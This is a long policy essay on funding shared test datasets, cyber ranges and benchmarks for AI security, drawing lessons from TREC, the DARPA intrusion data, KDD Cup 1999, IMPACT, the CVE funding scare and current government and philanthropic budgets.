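If another agency had started an equally good programme in 2000 at the same cost, only the benefits from earlier years could be credited to TREC. On the study's own figures, before discounting, TREC's net benefit would fall from $75 million to about $24 million. The ratio of benefits to costs would stay above three to one, because the later costs would be excluded along with the later benefits. The start date of an alternative programme therefore affects the size of TREC's net benefit much more than it affects whether TREC was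 good value.

*Information about Information*, by three of the people who wrote the RTI study, finds that research organisations using TREC's output built better search systems. But good research groups may also be more likely to use TREC.

### The claim about web search

In the RTI study, Rowe and colleagues estimated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. They combined data on how long people spent searching with answers to two more survey questions. On average, respondents thought people could find what they needed "215% faster" in 2009 than in 1999, and credited TREC with 32 per cent of the improvement.

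This estimate is much weaker than the others. The respondents were judging the influence of their own field, and few people could say confidently what share of a decade's progress came from one programme. The arithmetic is also unclear, since the study treats "215% faster" as taking about half the time, when it would normally mean about a third. People would also probably have searched less if search engines had stayed bad.

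Hal Varian, whose model of free-riding appeared earlier, was by then Google's chief economist. He told the RTI team that TREC had revived research on search, but that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections did not keep pace with those web companies used. Most of the decade in the estimate falls within that period of weaker influence. Rowe and colleagues were right to leave the saved hours out of their ratio.

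### The DARPA intrusion data

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems with DARPA funding. It built a small network that imitated an Air Force base, generated artificial traffic and launched attacks. Developers got several weeks of labelled traffic to train their systems, then ran them on unlabelled traffic. In 1999, eight sites took part and the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*).

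Real traffic contains private messages. It also can't be labelled reliably, because nobody can know the intention behind every connection (KDnuggets, 2007). Artificial traffic avoids both problems, but it is useful only if detectors respond to it as they would to real traffic.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no published evidence that Lincoln Laboratory's simulated traffic resembled real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent traffic, such as garbled packets from badly written software, and he found no sign that Lincoln had included any. The simulated network also carried little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits a second on the four days he checked, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in line with traffic, as he expected, a detector that raised ten a day on a network carrying 50 kilobits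 a second would raise about 100 a day in that building.

The attacks were unrealistic too. Scans and probes, by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, made up only about a fifth of the 1998 attacks. Most of the attacks targeted a few machines, so a developer who noticed this could have configured a detector to ignore the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so. He also disliked DARPA's wish for a single score per system, from which researchers could not learn why a system had failed.

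McHugh worked from the public record, so his critique shows only that Lincoln had not established that its data were sound. Other researchers later found faults in the data. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) cites work on "time to live", a counter in each packet that limits how far it can travel. Values of 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could therefore catch attacks by reading a number unrelated to what made them dangerous. The same could happen with a mock inbox if every hostile email came from the same invented domain.

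The evaluations were still valuable. Some researchers told McHugh that they owed much of their progress to the evaluations, although others said that a third to a half of their effort had gone on evaluation work of little or no benefit. In 1999 the organisers asked developers to explain each missed attack and false alarm, and McHugh thought these explanations far more useful than the scores. He blamed many of the evaluations' flaws on a lack of money for pilot studies and checking the data.

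### Why a flawed free dataset can hold a field back

The 1998 data stayed in use for years. For a data-mining contest in 1999, researchers turned the recorded traffic into a table with one row per network connection, each described by 41 features. This dataset, KDD Cup 1999, became the most widely used test for detectors that look for unusual behaviour.

Ten years later, Tavallaee and colleagues counted the duplicates. Only 1,074,992 of the 4,898,431 training records were distinct, so 78 per cent were copies, as were 75 per cent of the test records. Attacks were duplicated more than normal traffic, and 93 per cent of the attack records used for training were copies. Two kinds of attack that flood a network, and are easy to catch by other means, made up more than 71 per cent of the test set. A detector could therefore score well by recognising those two while missing the rare attacks in which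 an intruder takes over a machine.

The dataset was also far too easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard methods three times each. All 21 detectors correctly labelled about 98 per cent of the training records and 87 per cent of the test records, which left little room for new methods to show an improvement. Duplicate records could also distort the ranking of methods. One method scored only 65 per cent, largely because it mislabelled one record that appeared many times, and it did better on a version of the test that included that record only once.

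Researchers knew about McHugh's criticisms for most of that decade but kept using the data, for sensible reasons. The dataset was free, a replacement would have been expensive, and results on private data could not be compared with anyone else's. Each new paper that used the dataset also gave later researchers another result to compare against. Researchers reported detectors that caught 98 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms, but few commercial products used their methods. Using the dataset made this gap between published results and commercial use harder to see, though it did not necessarily cause it.

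DARPA's funding was not necessarily a mistake, since without it there might have been no common test at all. A modest amount spent on repairs would have helped a great deal, because removing duplicates is not difficult. Tavallaee and colleagues published a cleaned-up and harder version, NSL-KDD, but warned that it still had some of the problems McHugh had described. NSL-KDD has also had upkeep problems. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, notes that the original download is gone and that an unofficial copy survives on one person's GitHub page.

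### PREDICT and IMPACT

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to get real data to researchers through its PREDICT service, later renamed IMPACT. CAIDA, a California research centre that supplied some of the data, says in *The IMPACT Project* that the service gave vetted researchers current network data under controlled conditions.

IMPACT worked as a broker. The data stayed with the organisations that provided or hosted them, while the department ran a central catalogue and a common legal framework. Researchers had to apply for an account and then request each class of data, and providers and hosts had to sign agreements with the service. Applicants from abroad faced an extra step, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group describes as vetting by an Australian committee and then by the American team. The department's own *IMPACT is Advancing Cyber Security R&D* stressed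 that the data were free and that the common framework spared everyone separate negotiations.

IMPACT's weak point was its funding. Sandy Murphy, an engineer at Parsons, wrote on a mailing list for network operators that IMPACT's home page had announced the service would close in December 2018 for lack of funding. The notice also included a warning that "continued use of existing data will expire". Researchers could therefore have lost the right to use data already stored on their own machines, even halfway through a study.

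The service seems to have continued past that date, though for researchers planning their work, a postponed closure is not much better than an actual one. CAIDA's agreement with the department under IMPACT ran until September 2019 and was then extended to August 2020 without additional funding. In October 2020, a CAIDA web page still directed researchers to the IMPACT portal.

Vetted access makes this kind of failure more likely. The KDD Cup 1999 dataset stayed available without a budget because anyone could copy it. A controlled service needs staff to check applicants and renew agreements, so access ends when the funding does.

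### The CVE funding scare

The CVE catalogue, a much more widely used resource, came close to the same fate in 2025. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that software companies, security tools and defenders can all use the same number for the same flaw. MITRE runs the catalogue with money from CISA. On 15 April, MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day.

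CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. Several board members announced a non-profit foundation to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government sponsor, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract, which removed the new deadline of March 2026. The catalogue kept running throughout, but defenders around the world had learned that it depended on a contract with one agency.

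TREC had been less exposed because several agencies funded it. NIST supplied 39 per cent of its money, DARPA 20 per cent, and other US agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, 35 per cent. The RTI study records no DARPA money from 2003 to 2008, but TREC continued because other agencies were contributing about $1 million a year. All of these agencies were part of the US government, however, so a general spending cut could still have affected them at the same time.

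### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, paid for results instead of data. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Prizes totaled $29.5 million, about what TREC had cost over 19 years, not adjusted for inflation. In the August 2025 final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

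DARPA planted 70 flaws in real software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planting flaws gave DARPA a known total to score against, whereas the number of naturally occurring flaws is unknown. The discovery of existing flaws was some evidence that the systems had learned to do more than spot planted ones.

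The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had to release their systems as open source. The systems were still not easy to use, because the teams had written them for the competition's cloud computers, which DARPA shut down afterwards. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and members of Team Atlanta later built OSS-CRS, a framework for running the competitors' systems elsewhere. A prize can attract talented people quickly, but unless its funding also covers maintenance, somebody else has to make the winning software usable.

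### What carries over to AI security

Researchers could still use TREC's 1992 collection to measure progress in 1997 because its documents, such as newspaper articles from 1989, did not change as search systems improved. An attack dataset loses value much faster because attackers adapt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset costs £1 million and is worth £400,000 to its users in the first year. If it keeps its value for ten years, it returns £4 million. If its value halves every year, it returns less than £800,000 in total, which is less than it cost. If spending £150,000 a year from the second year onwards would maintain its original value, the ten-year cost would rise to £2.35 million, but the return would again be £4 million. TREC's ratio of more than three to one is therefore a poor forecast for a set of attacks that nobody updates.

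TREC ran a track on one problem with an adversary, spam, from 2005 to 2007. It used emails from Enron because privacy law made other real mail hard to obtain. Of the 25 survey respondents who had used the spam materials, 16 per cent called them very important to their research and 44 per cent called them not very important. For the web search track, the figures were 74 per cent and zero. The spam sample is small, but the result is not encouraging for AI security, because the spam track is the closest thing in the RTI study to a test of it.

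TREC also filled an obvious gap, since researchers in 1991 had no large shared collection. AI security now lacks shared collections of ordinary emails from real organisations and of records of real attacks on AI systems, though it already has collections of jailbreaks. Emails and attack records also change more slowly than the wording of attacks, so a funded collection of them should stay useful for longer.

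TREC's yearly cycle seems easier to copy. Participants could submit attacks as well as defences, and the organisers could run every attack against every defence, pooling attacks roughly as TREC pooled documents. They could also borrow TREC's rule against advertising that one had done best, which gave companies less to lose by taking part and doing badly. They could not copy the open discussion of every failure. At TREC, a frank account of why a system had missed a document helped only other people who built search systems, whereas explaining why an email assistant leaked a calendar would also help attackers trying to cause another leak.

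## Who pays for AI security testing now?

TREC's sponsors paid for test collections that any research group could use. Governments, foundations and AI companies now spend far more than that on AI safety and security, but most of the money goes to the funders' own tests or to general research on AI safety or cybersecurity. Only a small part seems to fund attack datasets, simulators or benchmarks that outsiders can use.

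The most complete account of this spending is a July 2026 white paper that the Paris Peace Forum wrote with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries. The two organisations hope to coordinate these funders themselves, so they had some reason to emphasise how fragmented the spending is.

### What the UK and US institutes can spend

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, but even over five years it would add £24 million a year.

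The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests leading systems before release, informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and researches solutions, partly through grants. Anyone can read the results it publishes, but a university that wants to run its own experiments on a cyber range gains little from a bigger AISI budget unless AISI shares its ranges or pays for other ones.

The Treasury's package also includes £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in British infrastructure. Both use AI for cyber defence and may make British networks safer without producing a test that anyone else can run.

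The American institute, CAISSI, has much less money. It was renamed after a September order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST still used the new name on 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). According to NIST's page on the centre, CAISSI's remit is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It also helps write security guidelines and makes voluntary agreements with developers.

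Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The instructions from Congress, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement but only a maximum for the centre. Under the invented figures used earlier, building Zero Energy would have cost $375,000 in staff time, so $10 million would pay for about 26 such ranges if the centre spent it on nothing else.

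CAISSI's next budget was still unsettled in mid-November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators had only just published their draft fiscal 2027 bills, with a funding deadline of 11 December. A House committee has backed a bill to authorise more money for the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The two institutes share some work. In July they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, 2026), which included results from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. This kind of cooperation saves each government some effort, but it gives outside researchers only the published results to build on.

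### Governments that test but don't fund outsiders

The Paris Peace Forum found that several governments have set up institutes to evaluate AI models without giving them money for outside research. The table summarises its findings for seven countries.

| Country | Government's own work | Money for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI tests models | Several grant schemes, some open to researchers abroad |
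| US | CAISSI tests models, and the NSA is responsible for classified benchmarks | None from CAISSI; university research relies chiefly on the National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| Canada | AI safety institute, launched in 2024 | Publishable research on robust, secure and safe AI, in projects worth several million dollars each |
| Germany | Security institute approved in June 2026 | A 2024 call on AI and IT security, but nothing so far from the institute |
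| France | INESIA, launched in 2025, studies risks that include AI-driven hacking | No grant scheme specified |
| Japan | AI safety institute tests models and runs red-teaming exercises | None from the institute |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency acts as a regulator | Up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, through venture capital for companies |

Institutes have good reasons to run tests themselves. They can examine unreleased models, and they can keep test material secret more easily than a grant recipient can. But when a university team has a good design for a mock inbox, its government may want the results yet have no budget for the work.

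Most existing grants are small or cover broader subjects. The UK government launched AISI's Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million for research on subjects ranging from protecting critical systems to public confidence in AI. UKAuthority reported that each project could receive up to £200,000. That could pay for a modest dataset, but probably not for a realistic cyber range and several years of repairs.

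AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme whose backers include Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The project shows that governments, companies and foundations can pool their money, but it funds work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), which overlaps only partly with security testing.

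American universities face more uncertainty, because House appropriators want to cut the NSF's budget by 20 per cent while senators want to raise it slightly. The NSF is also setting up a centre to widen access to computing power and other research resources, as Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. This could help a group that has a simulator but can't afford to run it. But the centre serves AI research in general, and the group would still need an isolated network and someone to watch the attacks.

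### The EU's planned testing platform

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) comes closer to paying for shared infrastructure. The Commission was responding to the fact that most development and independent testing of the most capable models happens outside the EU. European organisations also know little about how developers decide who gets access to them.

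The plan covers all three senses of AI security. To measure how well AI can attack, the Commission wants an EU capacity for evaluating models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commission will hold a dedicated call to establish one. To protect AI systems, the Commission plans to fund research on how well models withstand attacks. For cyber defence, it plans a secure testing platform and a Grand Challenge on using AI to repair software flaws. The European Commission (2026) also says its AI Factories can provide computing power for this work.

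Of these measures, the testing platform is the most like a shared cyber range. But the Paris Peace Forum found that it was still undecided whether the plan's money would support independent research or only regulators' evaluations and product deployment. If only companies testing their own products can use the platform, it will save them money without helping others check their claims.

The Commission also plans a blueprint for access to advanced models, including what to do if a developer restricts or withdraws that access. This may matter as much as the platform, since European testers can't evaluate a model they aren't allowed to use, even with an excellent test range.

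### Foundations

Philanthropists funded research on AI risks well before most governments did. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had granted about $330 million by 2023 and expected to give about $40 million more through a 2025 call for proposals on technical AI safety. By June 2026, Longview Philanthropy had directed over $204 million to reducing AI risks. The Paris Peace Forum could identify barely any of this money going to the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

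Cybersecurity has separate donors. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on its Cyber Initiative between 2014 and 2023, then closed it as planned. Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged $100 million in 2022, mainly to protect American infrastructure and communities. These donors have mostly supported policy work and non-profit groups, while governments and industry have paid for technical research.

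In July 2026 Hewlett announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, a five-year, $100 million programme whose first priority is protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. Its average of $20 million a year is twice the most that CAISSI could receive in fiscal 2026, but the programme covers more than testing. Hewlett could use it to fund a shared cyber range for power companies, or could spend all of the money without funding any datasets.

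Foundations can stop funding research. The FTX cryptocurrency exchange financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and the fund disappeared when the exchange collapsed in 2022. No other funder was ready to take over its grants. A testbed that relied on one foundation would have much the same weakness as IMPACT, which relied on one government department.

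### AI companies and testing companies

AI companies pay for a lot of security testing because they need it for their own products. They employ red teams, hire companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan, and sponsor prizes for new attacks. There is no reliable total for what they spend. Some of the results become public, but much of the work is never released.

AI companies also contribute to pooled funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. The Paris Peace Forum counts it among the few funds that cover both AI and cybersecurity. Through it, the companies pay for research they don't fully control, though the initial sum is small for four of the world's richest AI developers.

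Companies can offer use of their models instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits, according to HM Treasury. Similar credits would make security tests much cheaper to run, but they would also give developers another way to influence the people testing their models. Credits also can't be used to pay someone to label emails or repair a cyber range.

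Companies also sometimes build tests for governments. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, has worked with the American institute since 2025 under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes their first benchmark, a set of 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale says it held the questions back from developers. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. This approach could also produce security benchmarks. Scale says it could easily repeat the arrangement in other fields, though it would benefit commercially from doing so.

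### Four hundred dollars to one

According to the Paris Peace Forum paper, philanthropists give roughly $1 to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in making AI more capable, and almost none of that $1 goes to work that overlaps with cybersecurity.

The paper puts philanthropic funding at about $200 million a year and capability investment at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Those figures don't quite fit a ratio of 400 to one, which would put capability investment at only $80 billion. If capability investment were $300 billion, the ratio would be 1,500 to one.

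The comparison also leaves out government money, such as AISI's budget and Canada's grants, and everything AI companies spend on their own safety and security. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments spend $200 million a year and companies $1 billion. Adding these to the $200 million from philanthropy makes $1.4 billion, and the ratio falls from 1,500 to about 214. Counting only money for shared security tests would instead make the ratio far higher, since most safety research has nothing to do with them.

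Even an accurate ratio would not show how much money testing needs, because much of the spending on AI capability presumably goes on chips and buildings, and testing doesn't have to cost more when they do. A funder would learn more from a list of missing tests with a price for each. The Paris Peace Forum's headline figure is an odd choice, because the Forum concludes that the main problem is how funders allocate money, more than how little there is.

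### Five obstacles, and what money can do about them

The consultation asked researchers in AI safety, AI security and cybersecurity what held back work across these fields. The paper quotes them anonymously and groups the problems under five headings:

1. The fields think about threats differently. Cybersecurity researchers start from recorded incidents, while AI safety researchers often start from abilities that models don't have yet.
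2. Researchers can't reproduce one another's evaluations, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as adequate evidence.
3. Most independent researchers can use the best models only on terms that developers set and can withdraw.
4. Realistic tests need a lot of computing power. Models do better when testers let them use more of it, so a poor laboratory will underestimate what they can do.
5. Few people know both machine learning and practical security, and AI companies offer them higher pay and better equipment.

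Funders can buy computing power. They can also help with reproducibility by paying for a common testbed and requiring researchers to publish enough detail to repeat their work. Grants can't compel a developer to give access, though some jurisdictions are beginning to require it by law. Those laws mostly give access to regulators and the evaluators they choose, so an independent university group could still be denied it.

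The shortage of people is harder to fix quickly. If ten funders each start a new benchmark at the same time, they may compete for the same specialists. A shared project would use those specialists' time better.

Respondents also said that reviewers judged some work too applied for a research grant but too immature for funding meant for finished products. A simulator can easily fall into this gap. Building a mock inbox, for example, is mostly engineering, so an academic panel may see little new in it, while a cybersecurity agency may want something its staff can use immediately.

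### Five months before the money arrives

A representative of an American philanthropy told the consultation that going from a call for proposals to payment takes about five months at best. Board approval and payments abroad caused much of the delay. Public funders usually hold calls once a year and put proposals through several rounds of review. Researchers said that some threat scenarios were out of date before their projects began.

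A researcher who has an idea at a random time of year waits six months on average for the next annual call. If the money then takes five months to arrive and the test takes five more to build, the test is ready 16 months after the idea. At the faster of AISI's two estimated rates, the 20-hour test in the earlier example would be out of date after about 20 months, so it would be useful for only about four months, instead of 15 with immediate funding. At the slower rate, it would still be useful for about 19 months.

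Some funders are faster. UKAuthority reported that AISI promised decisions on Challenge Fund proposals within 12 weeks of submission, although payment would come later. Quick decisions also leave less time for expert review, which helps a public funder justify its choices and avoid paying for bad work.

Review is less reliable than that defence suggests. The Paris Peace Forum cites research in which two reviewers' detailed opinions of the same proposal agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Applying also takes time that researchers could spend on their work. The £5 million Challenge Fund could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant. If 250 teams applied and each spent £20,000 of staff time on its proposal (both figures are invented), the applications would cost as much as the whole fund.

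The Volkswagen Foundation has tried using a lottery to choose among proposals that passed a quality threshold, which avoids long arguments over small differences. The Paris Peace Forum found no published evidence that anyone had tried this for research on AI and cybersecurity. A lottery might suit small grants for new attacks, where speed matters and a bad choice wastes little money. It would be a poor way to choose who runs a cyber range, because a careless operator could let an attack reach real systems.

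Slow funding does less harm to work that stays useful, such as a collection of ordinary hospital emails. Its maintainers can also wait a few months for a decision if their existing funding doesn't run out first.

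## What could governments fund, and how should they choose?

Governments have to choose how to pay as well as what to pay for. A dataset of a hospital's ordinary emails, for example, needs a custodian for years, while research on a new attack against an email assistant may need funding this month. The table matches six kinds of spending to the funding method that seems to suit each best.

| Option | What it buys | Main running costs | How to pay |
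|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset stewardship | Ordinary emails, logs and incident records that outsiders can use legally | Labelling, privacy checks, legal work | Long contract |
| Shared cyber range | Isolated networks that many groups can attack or defend | Hosting, supervision, new networks | Contract, with a separate one for safety checks |
| Sequestered test | Scores that developers cannot train for directly | Staff, computing, new test cases | Permanent institution |
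| Computing credits | Test runs for groups that cannot afford them | Rise with use | Small grants |
| Long-term maintenance | Repairs to tools that people already use | Maintainers' pay | Renewable contract |
| Prizes | New attacks or defences | Prize money, judging, later upkeep | Prize, then a maintenance contract |

A grant pays for effort, so it suits research whose result nobody can specify in advance. A contract pays for a defined service, and the funder can withhold money if the supplier doesn't deliver. A permanent institution can protect secrets and retain experienced staff across projects, but it is hard to close if it performs badly.

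Prizes pay only for success, which protects the funder but puts the risk on the entrants. If ten equally good teams compete for £1 million, each will win £100,000 on average. A team that would have to spend £150,000 will enter only if it also wants the publicity or the experience. Small universities may not be able to take that risk, so a funder that wants them to compete should cover some of their costs.

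*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) suggests choosing the funding method by how mature the technology is. Fast grants suit early research. When the goal is clear, a government could fund a focused research organisation (a temporary team that builds one thing) or make an advance market commitment (a promise to buy a product if somebody builds it). For example, it could promise to buy 20,000 hours on any cyber range that passes an isolation test. This would guarantee the builder a customer without committing the government to pay for a range that fails the test.

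### An expert ranking of priorities

In July 2026, researchers from RAND, Irregular and other organisations published a ranking of AI security projects. Gekker and colleagues began with five interviews and a list of 60 ideas, which later grew to 68. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the projects' importance, seven others rated the effort required, and the researchers counted existing public efforts. They then calculated

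cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" is the new project. The formula assumes that every effort towards a goal contributes equally, so a project that joins nine others gets a tenth of the credit.

An "AI security resource hub" ranked first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29. It would be a curated collection of tools, guidance and links, with notes on what each is good for and when it was last reviewed. The hub scored only 8.75 for importance, compared with 42.73 for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect models and data while they are in use. But confidential computing scored just 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The difference comes from the formula's denominator, which can be found by dividing importance by cost-effectiveness and is about 3.8 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing.

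The importance scores also use an unusual scale. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The hub's published average and spread fit only one set of ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

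On the original five-point scale, the hub would average 2.75 and still beat the other 19 projects with published scores, because it needs little effort and has few rivals. But that scale makes it easier for a low-effort, fairly unimportant project to beat a high-effort, vital one. Either way, the hub is a poor guide to how a government should spend millions, because Gekker and colleagues think one or a few motivated curators could start it.

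The panel was small, and the researchers recruited it largely through their professional networks. They acknowledge they could not count private or secret efforts. Commercial interests are another concern. Standards for red teaming and methods for auditing AI companies both ranked in the top three for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular, whose researchers helped design the study, sells services of both kinds. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests and had them look for bias. This helps, but a funder should still get a second opinion before paying for something the ranking's authors sell.

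### An earlier survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a funder's question by inviting 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 did so. Respondents rated each area's importance for preventing severe harm and its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score out of 25.

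Evaluations of AI's cyber abilities ranked fifth, with 4.5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which multiply to a score of 19.13. Tests and measures for groups of interacting agents ranked seventh. Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection ranked 51st, with a score of 12.19, so respondents were more optimistic about measuring this kind of danger than about fixing a related weakness.

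O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending less than $10 million over the first two years on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI and testbeds for multiple agents. They recommend larger programmes over two to five years for infrastructure security, including confidential computing. Both studies therefore found confidential computing important but difficult, although Gekker and colleagues measured general effort instead of money.

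The exact ranks mean little. Only four people rated cyber evaluations, and if one had rated the area's importance one point lower, it would have fallen from fifth to joint eighth. Respondents also chose which areas to rate and were asked to stick to their own expertise, so they may have favoured their own fields. The survey closed in March 2025, before the models that broke into AISI's hardest ranges existed.

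### A calculation for a funder

Neither study asked whether a particular dataset would reach many users or how long it would last. A funder could estimate

value per pound = (users × yearly value to each × useful years × share that would not happen anyway) ÷ (building cost + upkeep)

For example, suppose a collection of ordinary hospital emails would have 60 users who each value it at £20,000 a year. Suppose also that it would stay useful for five years, and that there is a 90 per cent chance nobody else would build it. The expected benefit is £5.4 million. If it costs £1 million to build and £200,000 a year to maintain, each pound spent produces an expected benefit of £2.70.

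A new jailbreak dataset might have 200 users who each value it at £10,000, but stay useful for only a year and have a 90 per cent chance of appearing anyway. At a cost of £300,000, it would return about 67p per pound. It has more than three times as many users as the other project, so a funder that chose by expected downloads would pick it despite its lower return.

All these figures are invented, and real ones would be rough, but a funder would have to write down its assumptions and could check them later. It should also subtract any harm it expects attackers to cause by using the material.

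### What think tanks have proposed

Most of the large American proposals would expand the government's own testing centre, now called CAISSI. In May 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it, or $26 million for a limited version. IFP put the centre's funding at about $15 million, including a temporary loan.

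IFP budgets $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests. It sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of staff and overhead costs, and computing at 8 per cent. If the $84 million includes contracts, grants and computing, only about $7 million would go to outside suppliers and researchers. A government could therefore fund the whole proposal and still leave most university groups without a usable range.

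*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a more expensive version, an enlarged centre that would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The plan includes a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from hostile states. Some tests need such a facility, but a test of a commercial email assistant does not, because the tester can use the assistant as a customer would. Another FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a federally funded research centre to work alongside the existing one.

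Kraprayoon's proposal would send more money to outsiders, with about $40 million a year for fast grants and for fellowships for young researchers. It could start with a fellowship pilot of $5 million to $10 million. It also includes a consortium in which companies provide models and computing credits in return for early access to the results. This would help with access to models, but a company should not get early access to test cases that will later be used to judge its products. Under the proposal, companies would keep full commercial rights and the government could use the results for its own purposes. A shared testbed would also need terms that let universities, charities and other companies use it.

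ARI supports the Reliable AI Research Act, which would create two prize competitions, one on understanding how models make decisions and one on making them harder to manipulate. Senator Hassan's office puts the cost at $10 million over five years (*Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*). That averages $1 million a year for each competition, which could attract academic teams but is far less than the $29.5 million in prizes for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

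Congress has also considered very different sums for the testing centre. The American Leadership in AI Act would provide $10 million, according to ARI, and would write into law a national service that gives researchers computing power and datasets. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The sums differ so much partly because people disagree about what the centre is for, so a budget should specify which tests outsiders will be able to use.

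### Would public money replace private money?

AI companies already pay for many tests, and a subsidy could just replace their own spending. Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix failures that cost them customers but neglect research with no quick return. They may also neglect failures caused by interactions between different companies' agents, because it is unclear who would be liable.

Governments could limit displacement of private spending by funding work that companies have little reason to do themselves. A developer has a strong reason to test its own assistant before release, so a government shouldn't pay for that. The developer has much less reason to collect Swahili emails that its rivals could use too. Funders could also ask companies to match public money, but this doesn't prevent displacement if a company would have paid the full cost anyway.

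Some displacement of private spending is tolerable. If a public dataset saves ten companies from each building their own, private spending falls but nobody is worse protected, and the companies' specialists can work on something else. It is worse if a free government test drives out a good private one and then loses its funding. Before starting a rival to Gray Swan's tracker, for example, a government could offer to pay Gray Swan to leave its private questions with a trusted third party, in case the company stopped publishing.

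### Could contractors or developers take control?

A contractor that builds a cyber range also learns how to run it, which makes the contractor hard to replace. If a rival would have to spend £2 million rebuilding the software, the original contractor can overcharge by almost £2 million before the rival becomes cheaper. If the government owns the code and documentation, and a handover costs £200,000, the contractor can overcharge by only about £200,000. The government should therefore secure ownership before it signs the contract, while it still has other bidders.

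Large developers can influence a test by paying for it, supplying the models or sitting on the committee that designs it. IFP supports a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists fund work at NIST. That could bring in money quickly, but the companies should not choose which tests the foundation pays for. A September 2026 memo from FAS proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund auditors and decide who audits whom. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers in the hope of being hired again.

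Governments can also interfere with public testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST released a document on evaluation practice later that month. Even a well-funded public tester is of little use to outsiders if politicians can stop it from publishing. Its founding law could set publication deadlines and give its director a fixed term, and governments could give some of the money to outside testers.

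### Will the tests be obsolete before they pay off?

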